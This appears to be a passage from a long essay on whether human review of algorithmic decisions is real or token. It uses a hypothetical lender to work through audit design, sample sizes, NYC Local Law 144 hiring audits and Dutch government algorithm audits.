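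Gan and Gan would also test reviewers with the system switched off, because a handover fails if nobody can still do the work. They cite Budzyń and colleagues' endoscopy study, in which the rate at which doctors detected precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after AI came into routine use, although other changes may have contributed. American nuclear regulators address the same risk by requiring reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Fernhill could give each officer a few files a week without a score, which would keep their skills in use and provide the unaided decisions that McLaughlin and Spiess's method needs.

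### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers get feedback much sooner from planted errors than from real loan outcomes, but that may not be enough. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. Yet the participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned within a few dozen rounds when to distrust an overconfident system. They only had to judge whether the AI system was right, which may have kept their attention on its mistakes.

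Fernhill could imitate that by reporting the system's mistakes separately. Officers reading a monthly summary of overall results would mostly learn that the recommendations were good. A list of refusals that Fernhill reversed after correcting the data would show them where the system fails, and it would be ready in weeks. But it would contain only errors that applicants had found and challenged, so officers should not treat it as complete.

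### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen showed some of these problems, doubts that such repairs are enough. Green (2021) argues that laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms depend on an ability that people have not shown. The requirement creates a false sense of security. An agency that might have hesitated to buy a flawed tool goes ahead because a caseworker will check the results. If the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who signed, who had no say in how the tool worked or whether to use it.

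Green wants agencies, before they adopt a tool, to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the tool only after approval.

Suppose a welfare office wants to use a fraud score that wrongly flags 100 honest families a year. The office promises that caseworkers will review every flag. Under Green's proposal, it would first have to test how well the caseworkers recognise the score's mistakes. If they recognised 44 per cent, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, 56 honest families a year would still lose their benefits. The council could then decide whether to accept that number, which it couldn't estimate from the office's promise alone.

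The proposal has weaknesses. An agency could write a justification as routinely as a caseworker signs a form, and a public vote would not fix a bad test. Reviewers may also behave differently after a year with the tool than they did in a trial, so approval should expire unless the agency repeats the test. The comparison must also include the existing process. If caseworkers without the score wrongly accuse 150 honest families a year, rejecting the tool because it harms 56 would harm more families.

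### Defending the reviewer, or removing the step

People who defend human review can point to Allegheny County's call workers, who often resisted mistaken scores, and to the Dane County judge, whose decisions were better than the risk assessment's recommendations would have been. Both had information the score lacked and real freedom to disagree with it. Faas and colleagues cite a similar theory, in which reviewers need four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. On this view, a token review shows that an organisation failed to provide those conditions, and it should provide them rather than abandon the review.

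*Humans in the Loop* (2023), an article in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, agrees with Green that lawmakers have inserted humans carelessly. It recommends regulating the whole human-in-the-loop system, using lessons from human factors engineering, which studies how to fit machines and procedures to people. Gaube and colleagues divide this oversight into layers. One person corrects individual outputs, another monitors the overall results and has the system retrained if it drifts, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Most participants in the heart-sound trial missed the decline in accuracy, which would have been much easier to see in the overall results.

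This resembles Green's position in that both sides want evidence about the organisation as well as the reviewer. They differ mainly over whether an agency can use the tool while it works on improving the review. Someone who wants to improve the system may allow this, whereas Green would make the agency wait.

Others question whether every decision needs a person. Palmer argues in *The red flag for AI?* that authority, competence and independence should belong to the whole oversight system rather than to a human checkpoint inside each decision, and that the system should include clear ways to contest a decision and correct it quickly. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises the same possibility for medicine.

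There is evidence for this view. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review in which only 16 of 53 articles found that people assisted by an algorithm did better than both unassisted people and the algorithm alone. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* reports that an AI system identified every case of this dangerous heart-valve narrowing that independent experts had confirmed, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent. When the cardiologists could see the system's assessment, their reporting changed little, especially among the most experienced. If that result held generally, requiring cardiologists' approval would waste the system's correct diagnoses.

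But a hospital would need to know more before removing the cardiologist. A system that called every scan severe would also find every severe case, so the rate of false alarms matters just as much. The study also used a selected group of patients. AI assistance made the cardiologists faster and more consistent with one another, so the hospital has options other than ignoring the system or obeying it. In many of the 53 articles, the unaided human may have performed best, which would be a reason to drop the tool instead.

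The argument for removing the human step is strongest when the organisation can observe outcomes for every kind of case, has compared the score with reviewers on those outcomes, and keeps checking whether the score is getting worse. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions, although even the Swedish trial kept one radiologist on every scan. Fernhill could meet them for small loans if it approved a random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse and tracked repayment. It would still need people to hear challenges, because someone has to look up Ms Osei's missing credit limit. Those people would also need the authority to switch the score off if it stopped matching actual defaults.

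## How is a complete audit carried out?

Suppose Fernhill tells applicants and regulators that a human makes every lending decision, and an auditor has to check whether this is true. The order of the work matters because Fernhill cannot recreate records it never kept, and an auditor who sets the standard after seeing the results could choose one to fit those results.

### Finding every point where the score acts

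The auditor starts by following a few real applications from the web form to the decision letter, asking at each step what the software does with the score. Interviewing managers is not enough, because they tend to describe only the step they think of as the decision.

Suppose 20,000 people start an application in a year. Of these, 2,000 give up after they see a message from the website's checker that Fernhill will probably refuse them. A fraud score blocks another 1,000. Officers sign the decisions on the other 17,000, so Fernhill's claim is true for 85 per cent of applicants. An auditor who began with the officers' log would have put the figure at 100 per cent, because the log leaves out the 3,000 people who never reached an officer.

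The auditor should also list less obvious uses of the score, such as setting the interest rate or the order of the queue.

### The question and the unit

An audit could test how often officers would decide differently, for applicants with scores from 8 to 12 per cent, if the screen showed the score from a second, equally defensible model. This is a better question than "Does the score influence decisions?", which is too vague to test.

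The auditor also has to decide what to count. If one person applies three times, the second and third decisions probably depend on the first, so it is safer to count only first applications. The auditor should state in the final report what was counted, to avoid confusion like that over Spain's 95 per cent.

The auditor also has to choose what to compare the score with. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is often to apply a manual rule. If Fernhill would, without the score, refuse everyone with less than two years in their job, the auditor should compare the score with that rule as well as with officers working alone.

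### The record to keep

For each case, Fernhill should store:

| Record | What it allows the auditor to check |
|---|---|
| The score, recommendation and cut-off on the screen, and the model version | What the officer saw, even if someone later corrects the score |
| When the officer opened the file, the score and each document, and when they signed | Whether the officer had time to read the file and looked at anything besides the score |
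| The officer's first judgement, with the time | How far the score moved the officer |
| The final decision and the reasons for it | Overrides in each direction |
| Later corrections, complaints and repayments | Whether the score and the decision were right |

The model version is easy to forget. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, repeated some of its tests about five months later using a model name that did not refer to a fixed version, so it could not separate the effects of its settings from changes over time. An auditor comparing Fernhill's decisions in March and September would have the same problem if the lender had updated its model in June without recording the change.

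In a comment for Contestability, Kerry Thornhill distinguishes the factors that produced a score from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. Fernhill should store both, and the officer should write down the reasons at the time of the decision. The auditor should copy the existing logs before telling staff about the audit, because they may change how they work once they know.

### From the logs to the calibration check

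The first step is to analyse the logs, because this takes little effort. The auditor calculates the override rate separately for each recommendation and each officer, and looks for decisions signed too fast for anyone to have read the file.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking for rubber-stamping by auditing a sample of decisions in which the human agreed with the system. Fernhill could give 100 refusals that matched the recommendation to experienced officers who cannot see the score or the first decision. Officers disagree with each other even when nobody has seen a score, so the auditor also needs a second sample, of refusals originally made without one. If the experienced officers would approve 30 of the 100 refusals in the first sample and 25 of every 100 in the second, the score explains little of the disagreement.

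The auditor then runs one causal test, since one well-run test is better than several small ones. If Fernhill allows an experiment, the auditor can show officers one of two defensible scores at random. Otherwise, the auditor can look for a jump in refusals at the cut-off.

The calibration check then shows whether the scores were right, especially near the cut-off. It should use Fernhill's own borrowers, because a model that works for its vendor can fail elsewhere. Liu and colleagues mention a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent tests found that it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients.

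Finally, the auditor recalculates the main results for each relevant group of applicants, such as newcomers with short credit histories, and reports how many people each result covers.

### How many cases?

For a comparison of two equal groups of cases, the usual calculation is

*n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²*

Here n is the number of cases in each group, p is the average of the two approval rates, and d is the difference the auditor wants to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)². The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80 per cent chance (its power) of detecting a difference of size d if it exists.

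Suppose officers approve 50 per cent of applicants with one score, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 55 per cent with the other:

*n = 15.7 × 0.525 × 0.475 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570*

The test needs about 3,140 cases altogether. If the two models put 3,400 applicants a year on different sides of the cut-off, collecting those cases will take about 11 months. To detect a change half as large, Fernhill would need four times as many cases.

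An audit needs more cases when the outcome is rare, because the changes that matter are smaller. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent improves an applicant's chances by a tenth. If only 4 per cent of applicants succeed, the same relative improvement is a rise to 4.4 per cent, and detecting it takes about 39,500 cases in each group. Even the university admissions experiment, with thousands of cases, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 percentage points or more, which is nearly a quarter of the admission rate.

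Small groups of applicants cause a similar problem. If newcomers are a tenth of the applicants in the test, Fernhill needs 31,400 applicants in total to detect a 5-point effect among newcomers alone. Showing that a score affects one group more than another is harder still. Detecting a 5-point difference between the score's effects on two groups takes about 12,600 cases, four times the original total, even if the groups are the same size.

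These figures assume that Fernhill randomises cases. If it randomises officers instead, so that some always see one model's scores and others always see the other's, decisions by the same officer resemble each other and add less information. The auditor then multiplies n by

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ,*

where m is the number of cases per officer and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between officers. With 200 cases each and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 5, so Fernhill would need about 40 officers in each group. Raji and Liu describe a two-level design, used in other fields, that randomises both. Each officer would get a random share of cases with a score, and chance would then determine which cases those are.

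An auditor with fewer cases can still rule out large effects. With 300 cases in each group and approval rates around 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 points. If the measured effect is 2 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 10 points. The auditor can then rule out an effect of 20 points but should not report that the score has no influence.

A few dozen files can show that officers rely heavily on a score, but it takes thousands to show that they hardly rely on it at all. Suppose officers judge copies of 60 closed files, half with scores just below the cut-off and half with scores just above it. They approve 27 of the 30 with the better score and 4 of the 30 with the worse one. The difference is 77 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 93.

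### What would count as token review?

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for making AI applications accountable, separates ceremonial review (a formal sign-off) from substantive review (questioning the evidence and reasoning). An auditor needs to turn this distinction into a measurable standard before looking at the data.

High decisiveness alone does not show that the review is token, because a careful officer may also follow the score in close cases when the file contains nothing that points either way. Planted errors help to distinguish this officer from one who is just signing. I would call the review token if a different score reverses most decisions near the cut-off *and* officers object to files with planted errors no more often than to sound files. Officers who catch most of the planted errors are reviewing the files, even if the score settles the close cases.

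The second condition needs a reasonably large test. If officers object to one of ten planted errors and one of ten sound files, they may be ignoring the files, or the test may be too small to show that they can spot errors. The auditor should also apply the standard to each group of cases separately. Officers might review large loans properly but sign small ones without looking, and then Fernhill's claim would be true only for the large ones.

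### What auditors can do with less access

The sequence so far assumes that Fernhill cooperates fully. Many auditors get only the records, or have to work from outside.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, software and live cases | Randomise what officers see, plant errors, rerun the model with corrected data | Whether officers will behave the same way after the audit |
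| Records only | Compare officers, look for a jump at the cut-off, check calibration | What a different score would have changed away from the cut-off |
| None | Send matched test applications, collect applicants' scores and letters, read published audits | Usually, whether the software or a person caused a difference |

An outside auditor can sometimes get around that last problem by changing something that affects the software but not a human reader. Suppose an employer's software is known to misread CVs with two columns. The auditor sends 200 pairs of invented CVs. Both CVs in a pair have the same content, but one has a single column and the other has two. If the employer invites 40 of the single-column applicants and 20 of the others, the software is the likely cause, because a person can read both layouts. Testing a lender this way is riskier, since submitting an invented loan application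 may be illegal.

Outside auditors can also ask applicants to share the scores and letters they received. But people who were refused are more likely to volunteer, so the auditors cannot treat the volunteers as typical of all applicants.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

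The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), explain that this means one of three things:

- The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

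All three concern the score's influence on the decision, but the audit does not measure that influence. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates the share selected in each sex and racial group. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share in each group who score above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get an "impact ratio".

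Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to Fernhill, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks equal. But the hiring manager sees only the top 50 applicants, and 40 of them are men. She therefore sees 8 per cent of the men and 2 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.25. The published audit would also be the same whether she invited the top ten without reading any applications or ignored the scores and read all 1,000.

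In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 per cent, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, which American agencies generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. But the data were often poor. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If all these applicants belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if they had the same mix as the other applicants. A few audits used invented test data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

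Employers may also use data pooled from several companies, as long as they contributed some of it or have never used the tool. Readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require any specific action based on audit results, even bad ones, although discrimination laws still apply. The department does not approve auditors.

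Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool has enough influence to be covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies ignored the law or were exempt. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this problem.

The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence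 that employers were complying.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate, which could at least show how recruiters use the scores. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The city's oversight of its own software still depends on agencies reporting what they use, according to City & State (2026).

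### What national audit offices check

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch national audit office, reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that the government algorithms it audited could be analysed and were not black boxes. A year later, it checked nine algorithms against a framework of basic requirements, and six failed (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). Some of the nine only supported staff, for example by helping to send traffic fines to the right address, while others made decisions partly automatically.

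The office also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Checks like these can reveal bad data or missing safeguards, but an algorithm that meets every basic requirement may still decide cases that officials merely sign. Governments also need to know which algorithms they use. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the audit office counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed about half of them for dangers, and only 5 per cent were in the official register. In February 2026, Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) described faulty predictions of whether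 prisoners would reoffend.

### How people game and misread an audit

Suppose Fernhill responds to a critical audit by requiring officers to override 5 per cent of recommendations. An officer who needs ten overrides and has made only three by the last day of the month can reverse seven borderline decisions without reading the files. The override rate looks better, but seven people have received arbitrary decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. The auditor can also check whether overrides cluster at the end of the month.

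Officers can meet a minimum review time without reviewing the file. If they must spend ten minutes on each file, they can open it and answer emails. Many review times just over ten minutes would suggest this, particularly if the officer opened no documents. But an officer can also open every document without reading it, so planted errors are a better test because the officer has to notice them to pass.

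First judgements are useful only if officers make them before seeing the score. An officer who can find the score on another screen may copy it and record it as their own estimate. To detect this, Fernhill could delay scoring for a random sample of files until officers have recorded their estimates. If officers' estimates are much closer to the scores on the other files than in the sample, they have probably been looking at the scores first.

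Officers may also work more carefully because they know about the audit. If they reversed 2 per cent of recommended refusals in the months before the auditor arrived and 9 per cent in the weeks after, the 2 per cent is a better guide to normal practice, unless the mix of cases changed. The increase also suggests that officers can find more to question when they have a reason to look.

An average reversal rate can hide officers who always follow the score. Suppose ten officers each handle 200 recommended refusals. Eight of them reverse 10 per cent and two reverse none. The overall rate of 8 per cent may seem reasonable, but 400 applicants had an officer who never disagreed with the software. The auditor should therefore publish the spread of reversal rates across officers, without names if necessary.

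An officer who has handled only a few cases may review them carefully and still have no overrides. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is therefore too harsh on such officers when it argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a careful officer catches half of the errors, so overrides 2.5 per cent of recommendations. That officer would have no overrides in 60 cases about 22 per cent of the time, but in 200 cases less than 1 per cent of the time.
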